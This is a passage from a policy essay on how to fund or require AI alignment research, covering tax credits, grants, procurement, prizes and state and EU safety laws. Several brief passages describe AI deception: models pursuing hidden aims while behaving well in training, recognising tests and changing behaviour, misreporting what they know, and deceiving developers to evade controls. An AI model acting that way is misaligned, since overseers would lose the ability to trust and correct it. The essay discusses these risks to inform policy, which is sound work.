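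A company would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings (redacted where security required it), and maintain a public safety framework explaining how it assesses risks and responds to incidents. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, Haykel adds that the framework should include "if-then" commitments, which set out what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had public frameworks, so they would have had to do little more than keep them up to date to meet this condition.

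The list of eight areas is broad enough that a company could collect the full credit without doing any alignment research. Data privacy and fairness are worthwhile, but customers and existing laws already give companies some reason to work on them. A company that can choose freely will tend to pick the areas most useful to it commercially, so the subsidy will do least for research that customers cannot see.

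Haykel illustrates the credit with a fictional developer, Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The credit is 25 percent of that spending, or $10 million, but Haykel calls this amount the "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. A $10 million credit would cut Matrix's tax bill by $10 million, whereas exempting $10 million of income would cut it by only $2.1 million at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent.

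The rule about the previous year creates a third possibility. It may be a test that a company has to pass before it claims the credit on all its research, or it may limit the credit to the increase in research spending. If Matrix spent $35 million the year before, the increase is $5 million and the credit on it is $1.25 million. Without any benefit, Matrix would owe $210 million in tax.

| Reading of the proposal | Benefit to Matrix | Tax bill | Public cost for each dollar of increased research |
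|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent credit on all $40 million | $10 million | $200 million | $2.00 |
| Exemption of $10 million of income | $2.1 million | $207.9 million | 42 cents |
| 25 percent credit on the $5 million increase | $1.25 million | $208.75 million | 25 cents |

The last column assumes that Matrix would have kept its spending at $35 million without the incentive and raised it to $40 million under any of the three versions. The real response would differ, and it would probably be smallest under the exemption, which returns only about five cents per dollar spent. The forum note *Tax incentives for AI safety* suggests a somewhat larger benefit of the same type, in which a company deducts half of a safety researcher's salary a second time. At a 21 percent tax rate, that is worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary.

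The credit on all $40 million is the most generous version and probably the one the group intended, but it would let a tiny increase in spending trigger a large credit. Matrix would collect about $8.75 million if it raised its spending from $35 million by one dollar, but nothing if it kept its spending level. A company could also gain by bunching its research. Spending $40 million in each of two years would earn no credit in the second year, while spending $20 million and then $60 million would earn $15 million in the second year for the same total.

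Paying only for the increase avoids the windfall, and Matrix still gets back 25 cents of each new dollar in the first year. But each year's spending becomes the next year's baseline, so the company is paid for an increase only once. If Matrix keeps its research at $40 million for ten years, it spends an extra $50 million and receives $1.25 million, or 2.5 percent. A baseline fixed in the year the law passed would give the company a much stronger reason to make the increase permanent, though it would also reward growth that would have happened anyway.

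Even on the first reading, a 25 percent credit is too small for the $10 million project, but it would be enough for projects that already come close to paying for themselves. Those are likely to be the projects with the clearest commercial benefits.

### Developers that owe no tax, and the credit they already have

An ordinary tax credit is worth nothing to a company in a year when it owes no tax. Many AI developers have spent more than they earned, and a young company that does only alignment research may have no revenue at all. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be "refundable, transferable, or tradeable" for developers operating at a loss. If the credit is refundable and exceeds the company's tax bill, the government pays the company the difference in cash. If it is transferable, the company can sell it to a profitable business. If Matrix owed no tax and sold its $10 million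 credit for $9 million, taxpayers would give up $10 million, and the other $1 million might go to a bank or an oil company with no role in AI.

Refundable credits are simpler, but they look much more like cash payments to AI companies, which makes them harder to defend to voters. Mistaken claims also cost more, because the government has to recover money it has already paid out.

All of this would add to a large existing subsidy for research of every kind. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, AI companies can claim an ordinary federal tax credit of up to 20 percent of qualifying research costs above a base amount, or 14 percent under a simpler method. Since July 2025 they have also been able to deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years. SIEPR's *Bad breaks*, a policy brief from Stanford, estimates that the research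 deduction and credit were together worth more than $100 billion to American companies in 2021.

Both benefits apply equally to making a model safer and making it more capable, so most of the money goes to whatever kind of research the company does most. If a developer divided its qualifying costs between safety and other research as Anthropic divided its compute in July 2026, the government would provide about $16 for other research for every dollar of ordinary subsidy for safety research. In principle, Congress could favour safety at no extra cost by reducing the ordinary credit for capabilities work. But it would still need the same dividing line between the two kinds of research, and it would be raising taxes on AI companies, which would lose the political advantage that led Eyal-Cohen and Arbel to choose the tax code.

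### Grants to outside researchers

Universities and charities gain little from a credit against profit tax, because they mostly don't pay that tax. Grants can fund them, and also let someone other than the developer choose the research.

The largest government-led example is the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards, when the fund had reached £27 million. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and, after expert review of the full proposals, funded 60. The average grant was therefore about £450,000, and roughly one application in thirteen succeeded.

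One of the projects brings the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris into alignment research to study how the rules and information around an AI system shape its behaviour. A company would have little reason to pay for such work, because the benefits are distant and anybody could use the results. Another project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, aims to make the outcome of AI training more predictable, and will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance. Public money for alignment can evidently also fund some capabilities research, even when expert reviewers choose the projects.

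OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that frontier developers are better placed to do research that needs their newest models and a great deal of computing, while outsiders can do theoretical and exploratory work that doesn't fit any company's plans. Outsiders would also still be useful if today's main methods turned out not to scale. On this view, a tax credit and a grant programme would pay for largely different research, so a government with enough money could reasonably offer both.

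In October 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, pledged British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said that AI capabilities and AI safety must improve together, as trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reported. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) puts the support for academic laboratories at $50 million a year. Projects led by Oxford and University College London will study the safety of AI agents and the security of open models.

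According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), the researchers will receive computing capacity, not grant money, from British cloud companies that NVIDIA had not yet named and on terms it had not settled. This removes an obstacle for academics who want to run experiments on large models, but it doesn't pay salaries. If the $250 million reflects market prices, providing the capacity may cost NVIDIA considerably less, since it is a chipmaker.

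Coefficient Giving, a private foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has committed much more money to a single organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant to a new non-profit for rigorous alignment research, with $108 million guaranteed and $52 million depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the money six weeks after the first conversation. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant its largest for AI safety. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation, the full grant is more than four times the total that the Alignment Project divided among 60 organisations.

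Resolution is fast and large enough to do things that separate academic grants cannot. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, pays well above academic rates, and wants to use AI to automate much of its theoretical research. But a portfolio of sixty projects is less likely to fail all at once. If Resolution's central idea is wrong, a large share of the field's new money will have gone into it, although Resolution also considers evidence of why alignment is hard a worthwhile result.

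### Cost and scale

A subsidy for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars is easy to criticise, and the easiest way to waste public money would be to fund research that the companies would have done anyway. Under the full credit, the public paid $10 million for $5 million of new research at Matrix, or $2 per new dollar of research, assuming the credit caused the whole increase. If Matrix had already planned half of the increase, each new dollar of research would have cost the public $4.

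Supporters can reply that the total would still be modest. Anthropic's safety research used at most about $600 million of compute in the third quarter of 2026, on the generous assumptions made earlier. At that rate, a year's compute would come to at most about $2.4 billion, and a 25 percent credit would cost at most about $600 million, compared with over $100 billion for the general research incentives in 2021. Arbel adds that Congress could cut the credit if progress in AI stalled, or raise it if progress continued. Whether the credit is good value depends almost entirely on how much new research it would produce, and nobody has measured that for AI safety.

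Grants can pay for work that clearly would not have happened otherwise, but so far they are tiny next to the industry. Quinn asked whether the Alignment Project could keep pace with the industry's explosive growth. Its £27 million is about $36 million, which would have paid for about eight hours of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This comparison is a little less relevant to theoretical research, where £450,000 can keep a small team working for a year or more. But the small budget is a serious worry for any project that needs experiments on large models, and donated computing helps those projects most.

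### Politics and dependence

Arbel thinks a credit could pass where a mandate could not. It imposes no compliance costs and does not slow anyone down, and a senator could present it as investing in American leadership. It also does not prevent stricter laws later, and legislators might learn from the subsidised research which standards are worth requiring.

Congress has so far given this theory little support. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget package, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The package became law in July 2025 without the credit. It did introduce the immediate deduction for domestic research, which gave AI companies a tax benefit for capabilities work as well as safety work. As of December 2026 the United States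 has no tax credit specifically for AI safety research, and no other country appears to have one. That doesn't prove the idea is unpopular, since budget bills leave out most of what advocacy groups ask for. But even a subsidy that costs companies nothing has to compete with other uses of public money, and this one has fewer organised supporters than a tax cut for research in general.

Philanthropy doesn't need a vote, but Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list on the stock market.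 Anthropic has now listed, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until next spring, and a fall in the share price before then would reduce what they can give.

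Money from AI companies could also influence research without anyone giving instructions. A researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the donor. OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, says its money does not affect the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that experts have already vetted. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about twelve projects. Having a government institute choose the recipients is a much better safeguard than leaving the choice to a company's own grant committee, but it cannot stop a displeased donor from withholding money from the next round.

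Having several funders reduces the risk. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving among the research group's supporters. Resolution started with one funder and hopes to attract others once it has results.

Public money would depend less on AI share prices, but governments change their plans too. When UK AISI announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, *The Alignment Project* had closed to applicants, and AISI was telling them that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers from the AISI team that ran the first round had meanwhile helped to found Resolution.

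## The view that buyers should pay for safer AI

Even a government that cannot promise research money for more than a year or two buys software regularly, and it can attach conditions to those purchases, as can a bank or a hospital group. In the earlier example, a customer made a loss-making alignment project profitable by adding $5 million to a contract, without a new law. Supporters also like paying for a finished product because companies then earn nothing from safety research that doesn't work. But this approach requires buyers who can tell which product is safer and want to buy it.

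### The tools a buyer has

The simplest tool is a minimum condition, such as refusing to consider any model without an independent test report. This gives every bidder a strong reason to meet the condition but no reason to exceed it. A preference, which gives safer models extra points when bids are scored, rewards developers for going further. If a department scores bids out of 100 and gives ten of the points for an outside safety evaluation, a developer with full marks for safety beats a rival with none even when it is nine points behind on price and quality. A rival that is eleven points ahead still wins, so a preference doesn't guarantee any level of safety in the model the department buys.

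A government can also give other buyers a tax credit for choosing safer products. To encourage the development of products that don't exist yet, it can offer a prize to whoever reaches a stated goal, or make an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy a product at an agreed price if somebody develops one that meets a specification. Prizes and advance market commitments are forms of pull funding, which pays for results, whereas a grant pays for the effort.

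### A 10 percent credit for certified AI

Arbel, who also supports research credits, proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for businesses and individuals who subscribe to certified AI services. He gives the example of a 10 percent credit per token. Suppose a law firm is choosing between a certified provider, which would charge $1 million for a year's work, and an uncertified one.

| Uncertified provider's price | Certified provider's price | Certified price after the credit | Cheaper choice |
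|---|---|---|---|
| $950,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | Certified, by $50,000 |
| $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | Neither |
| $850,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | Uncertified, by $50,000 |

The certified provider can therefore charge up to about 11 percent more than its rival before it loses its price advantage, and the extra revenue could pay for alignment work. Suppose a provider sells $36 million of services at the same prices as its rivals. If it becomes the only one with a certificate, it can charge $40 million for the same services, and its customers pay no more than before because they get $4 million back. The extra $4 million would cover the shortfall on the $10 million project.

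But under the same arithmetic, a provider with $3.6 billion of sales would get an extra $400 million for doing the same $10 million project. Unlike a research credit, whose cost rises with the amount of research, a usage credit costs more as people buy more AI, whether or not anyone does more safety work. If every provider earned the certificate, competition would push them to pass the credit on to customers as lower prices, and the public would be subsidising AI use in general. Providers would still have a reason to keep the certificate, since one that let it lapse would have to undercut the others by 10 percent.

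Arbel's best argument for the credit is that it reaches foreign developers. He says that Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers all redesigned products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. An American research credit would have little effect on what a developer in China works on, but a certificate that American customers wanted might change it.

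AI safety is harder to certify than a refrigerator's efficiency, which a laboratory can measure with a meter. Arbel's certificate would cover robustness to adversarial inputs, resistance to deceptive alignment (in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim), the interpretability of the model's core reasoning, and safeguards against autonomous misuse. He accepts that a comprehensive set of criteria may not exist yet, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. An early certificate would therefore mostly cover what testers can already measure, and the discount would apply to models whose deeper aims nobody had been able to check. In their 2025 draft, Arbel and Eyal suggested relying on standards from bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency. Narotzki reports that they also conceded in the draft that tax authorities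 may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI.

Even a simple measurement fails when the product can detect the test and change its behaviour. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until it was over, so the cars were certified. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

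Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that demonstrate safety leadership. Members would get priority consideration in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, streamlined regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. This would be cheap, but priority consideration does not commit the government to buying anything. Lighter regulatory compliance also seems a risky reward, because it would reduce scrutiny of a company when an error in its safety assessment matters most.

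Arbel would add a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. His precedent is the Baldrige award for quality, which carries no cash. NIST, which runs the award and so had an interest in the answer, commissioned a study that put its benefits at roughly 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a federal workplace-safety scheme whose members have injury rates about half the industry average. Careful employers are the most likely to join, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the scheme caused.

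### What governments ask of suppliers now

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the American government, has a new contract clause for large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints.

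Much of the rest concerns government data. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, adds that a supplier must report a material violation within 72 hours and that the clause takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service.

Two of these conditions come close to alignment. Researchers work on getting models to admit uncertainty, and a buyer worried about alignment would want to know that a supplier had loosened a model's behavioural constraints. But a supplier that loosens them still meets the notice condition if it reports the change on time. Neither condition requires the supplier to do alignment research or show how the model behaves when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

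*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a separate memo from OMB, the White House budget office, is mainly about political neutrality. It told agencies to buy models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and left national security systems to other policies. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* gives 11 March 2026 as the deadline for agencies to revise their purchasing rules. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing suppliers to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If self-evaluation is inadequate for detecting political bias, which outsiders can at least look for in a model's answers, it would be much less adequate for detecting hidden objectives.

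In Europe, public buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses, which procurement experts revised in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The full version, for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the contract, keep records of how the system operates, design it so that people can oversee it, and meet agreed levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Human oversight matters for alignment because a person who can stop a misbehaving system limits the damage. But the clauses are written around a particular use, such as sorting benefit claims. A city council that used them for this would learn a good deal about its benefits system and very little about whether the underlying general-purpose model has aims that its developer missed.

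### Anthropic and the Department of War

The largest test of government buying power in AI so far came when a developer refused to remove safeguards. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

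Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later an official ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

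Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before. The consequences went well beyond the lost contract, as the German broadcaster DW explains: other defence contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their government work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to halt their contracts with the company.

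Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, with opposite results. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the department had relied on two separate laws, so a ruling on one designation left the other in force. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in late March. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* points out that the department remained free to choose other suppliers. In August, Lin ruled that the department had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI.

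The appeals court in Washington that heard the challenge to the second designation refused to suspend it in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By then the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

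On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department could reasonably argue that an elected government decides which military operations are lawful, and that a commander cannot rely on a tool that might refuse an order halfway through. It could even say it was demanding alignment, with the user's intentions instead of the developer's. But the safeguards protected people who were neither user nor developer, such as Americans whom the government might want to watch. Any harm to those people would be an externality of the contract, just as it would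 be if the developer were careless, and the buyer had no commercial reason to represent them.

GSA's first draft of its own clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took a similar approach. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates the draft to 6 March, the day of the department's removal order. The draft gave the government a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and provided that a system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It did not require suppliers to retrain their models. GSA dropped both provisions in June after strong objections from industry. Until then, a developer reading the draft had good reason to think that a safeguard it had chosen itself could make its model harder to sell to any federal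 agency.

### Why a promise to buy worked for vaccines

Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, as a good use of government buying power. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine if the drug regulator authorised it. The regulator had already said that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective. The companies then gave the vaccine to half of some 43,000 volunteers and a placebo to the rest. Of the first 170 people to fall ill with COVID-19, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. This showed that the vaccine was about 95 percent effective, so the government did not have to rely on the companies' word.

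In an earlier commitment, made in 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. The disease killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, and most of its victims could not pay for a vaccine. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for an initial share of their supply and agreed to charge no more than $3.50 after that. To qualify, a vaccine had to cover specified strains and meet other requirements. The World Bank guaranteed the money, so companies did not have to trust that later governments would pay. But suitable vaccines were already close to completion, and the commitment mainly gave companies a reason to build factories. It is weaker evidence that a commitment can lead to discoveries, which alignment probably needs.

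Nobody can run a similar trial for alignment as a whole, but a buyer could write a specification for something narrower. For example, an independent panel could take 100 models and secretly train 50 of them to pursue a hidden aim. A group of governments could then promise $50 million for a tool that identifies at least 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags no more than five of the others, on condition that every developer may use it for free. This would deal with the copying problem, because the governments would pay the inventor, who would lose nothing when rivals adopted the tool.

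This has two difficulties. Aims that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than aims that emerge by accident in training. And the vaccine trial enrolled the same kind of people who would later get the vaccine, whereas developers would need the tool to work on models more capable than any in the trial. The governments could hold back half the money until the tool had worked on the next two generations of models. That would give the inventor a reason to keep improving it, but a small company with salaries to pay now might not be able to wait.

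### A prize for an alignment problem

Prizes can be specified less precisely, because judges can use discretion. The Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, ran one in early 2022 on how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond and a thief tampers with the camera. The model may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but ordinary training could still teach it to say what a person watching the screen would believe.

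Entrants proposed a training method in writing, and the organisers looked for a case where it would still produce a misleading model. They offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for proposals that held up well enough to be useful. Of the 197 proposals they received, 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 each, and 24 received an honourable mention worth $1,000. The organisers spent $274,000 in all, and the problem was still open when the contest closed. Having judges attack each proposal is a good substitute for a test that does not exist yet, although it can only rule out failures that the judges think of.

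The Inverse Scaling Prize, later the same year, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. No entry met the standard for the $100,000 grand prize or a second prize, so the organisers awarded only eleven third prizes of $5,000 each. This came to $55,000, whereas donors to a grant programme would have spent the full $250,000.

Prizes of this size pay for a few weeks of somebody's thinking and are much too small to change what a frontier developer does with its computers. The entrant also bears the risk of losing. A company with a one-in-four chance of winning would need a prize of at least $16 million to take on the $10 million project, assuming that customers paid $6 million whether or not it won, leaving a $4 million gap.

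### How far government demand reaches

Anthropic's $200 million contract would have paid for less than two days of its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Arbel cites the dispute as evidence that federal purchasing can be "incredibly consequential" even for leading developers. He is right about the size of the threat, but most of it came from the label and its consequences for other contractors. The department could impose that label under national security law, whereas a health ministry that wanted better-aligned models could use only its purchases as leverage.

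Those orders would influence the wider market most if suppliers sold everyone the same model. But Vincent reports that the department is already deploying versions of frontier models tuned for military use. A developer that can make a special version for one customer can meet that customer's safety conditions there without changing the model everyone else uses.

Suppliers have leverage too. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the changes to the GSA clause after industry objected to the first draft. A ban on foreign AI components became a duty to "maximize" the use of American models, and suppliers gained a limit on their liability and protection for trade secrets. Some of these changes were sensible, but they also suggest that a government that badly wants a product will have trouble insisting on expensive alignment work, especially if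 only a few companies can supply the product.

Banks, hospitals and insurers together buy far more AI than any single ministry. If they agreed to require the same certificate, a developer could not easily ignore them, and each would pay only a small part of the cost of testing. But they would mostly want tests for failures that could hurt their own business, such as mishandling a customer's money, rather than research on whether the next model could escape its developer's control.

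## The view that the law should require it

A legal requirement applies to every developer within its scope, regardless of what customers want. That includes developers that would never claim a tax credit or bid for a cautious buyer's contract. By contrast, when a bank asks for a safety certificate to protect itself, a developer that finds the certificate too expensive can sell to a less demanding customer.

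One careless company may be enough to cause a disaster. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on their safety frameworks, with results from C to F. It said the lack of a common regulatory floor allowed some companies to neglect basic safeguards while a few motivated ones adopted stronger controls. A subsidy would do little to help the weaker companies improve, since the companies most willing to claim it are probably those already near the top. However, the two companies that failed, Zhipu and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and an American law can reach them only through what they sell in the United States.

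Alignment work also costs each company less when the law requires it of everyone than when one company does it alone. In the earlier example, losing $5 million in sales to rivals during a delay widened the gap on the alignment project from $4 million to $9 million. If the law delays every rival equally, none of them takes those sales, and the gap shrinks back to $4 million. The company's owners or customers cover that amount, which many people consider fairer than charging taxpayers.

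Some people inside the industry seem to want such a rule. In July 2026, employees of rival developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts more than 1,300. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Signing a statement is easy, and a company can support regulation in general while lobbying against a particular bill. Still, these calls are roughly what one would expect from people who would accept the burden of caution if their competitors had to accept it too.

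### What the current laws require

A law can require a developer to publish its safety practices, let outsiders check them, meet a set standard, or spend a set amount on safety research. American states have mostly required developers to publish.

California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill's official summary (California Legislature's *SB 53*). "Large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue, and "frontier" means having trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report violations. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls,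 if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception is an alignment failure, so the law does at least require companies to report some alignment failures to the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, will also require annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

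The EU's AI Act goes further in principle. Since August 2025, it has required companies to test general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and lists loss of control as one of the risks. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for violating the Act's requirements.

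| Law | Applies from | Outside audits | Level of safety required | Minimum spending on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | No | Whatever the company's framework promises | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | No | Whatever the company's framework promises | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Whatever the company's framework promises | None |
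| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | In some cases, under the code | Mitigation of systemic risks, with no fixed level | None |

None of these laws requires a company to do alignment research. The EU's comes closest, because a company that has to reduce the risk of losing control of its model must spend money on that, but it could spend it all on monitoring and security. Under the state laws, a developer could comply by publishing a plan that relies on monitoring and funds no alignment research, and then following it.

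Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the 25 percent tax credit, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires safety practices adequate to the risk. It adds that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them. SB 53 makes this somewhat harder, since a company now has to follow the framework it has published. But the threat of a fine for breaking a promise gives companies a reason to make vague ones, and a company may revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

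The American fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, far below the $4 million needed to make the earlier alignment project worth doing. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $40 billion in revenue would be $1.2 billion.

### Whether regulators know what to require

The government could go further and set the standard itself. Bryan and Teodoridis doubt that it knows enough to do this well. They point out that the EU's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, runs to over 100 pages and never mentions large language models. The final Act covers general-purpose models, partly because ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating.

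Their example from nuclear power is more worrying. In the 1950s, engineers were studying dozens of reactor designs that differed widely in safety and efficiency. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules increasingly favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate nuclear power worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either safety or efficiency. A regulator could have made the same mistake with alignment in 2023 by requiring reinforcement learning from human feedback, which nearly every major developer already used. Companies would then have had a legal reason to keep refining a method that few researchers expect to be enough for systems more capable than people.

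Bryan and Teodoridis would therefore limit advance restrictions to harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable, and would write rules that set goals instead of methods. But even a goal needs wording that an inspector can apply. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose wording doesn't match their purpose, and discusses compute thresholds as a possible example. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will no longer cover them.

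ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a standard that a federal regulator would update on a fixed cycle. The regulator would draw on government tests and independent research as well as developers' existing practices, and could never lower the required margin of safety. Each company's framework would have to cover five dangers, one of which is loss of control, including misalignment. The company would have to explain why its tests are sufficient and at what point it would respond. Government examiners would check whether the company followed its framework and, separately, whether the framework was good enough. If the company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would have to halt development or deployment until they resolved the dispute.

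Such a standard could force companies to do alignment research without mentioning it. If a company has to show that its next model will stay under control, and nobody yet knows how to show this, the company has to find out. The Clean Air Act of 1970 similarly required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, although the companies said they did not have the technology. They missed the deadlines and won extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Alignment is harder to test than exhaust emissions, which inspectors could measure directly. A test for alignment may fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, and a regulator who isn't sure of the tests will find it hard to keep a very valuable product off the market.

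How well a law is enforced matters as much as the standard it sets. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, developers could therefore release models before it had finished evaluating them.

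Without a written standard, companies may still be regulated. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect kept Anthropic from freely deploying its Mythos-class models, and it asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme, and its later blueprint says the criteria are unspecified. Under the blueprint, an emergency order to stop a developer would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Even companies that dislike regulation might reasonably prefer such a law, particularly after the Department of War punished Anthropic for keeping its safeguards.

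### Large companies and small ones

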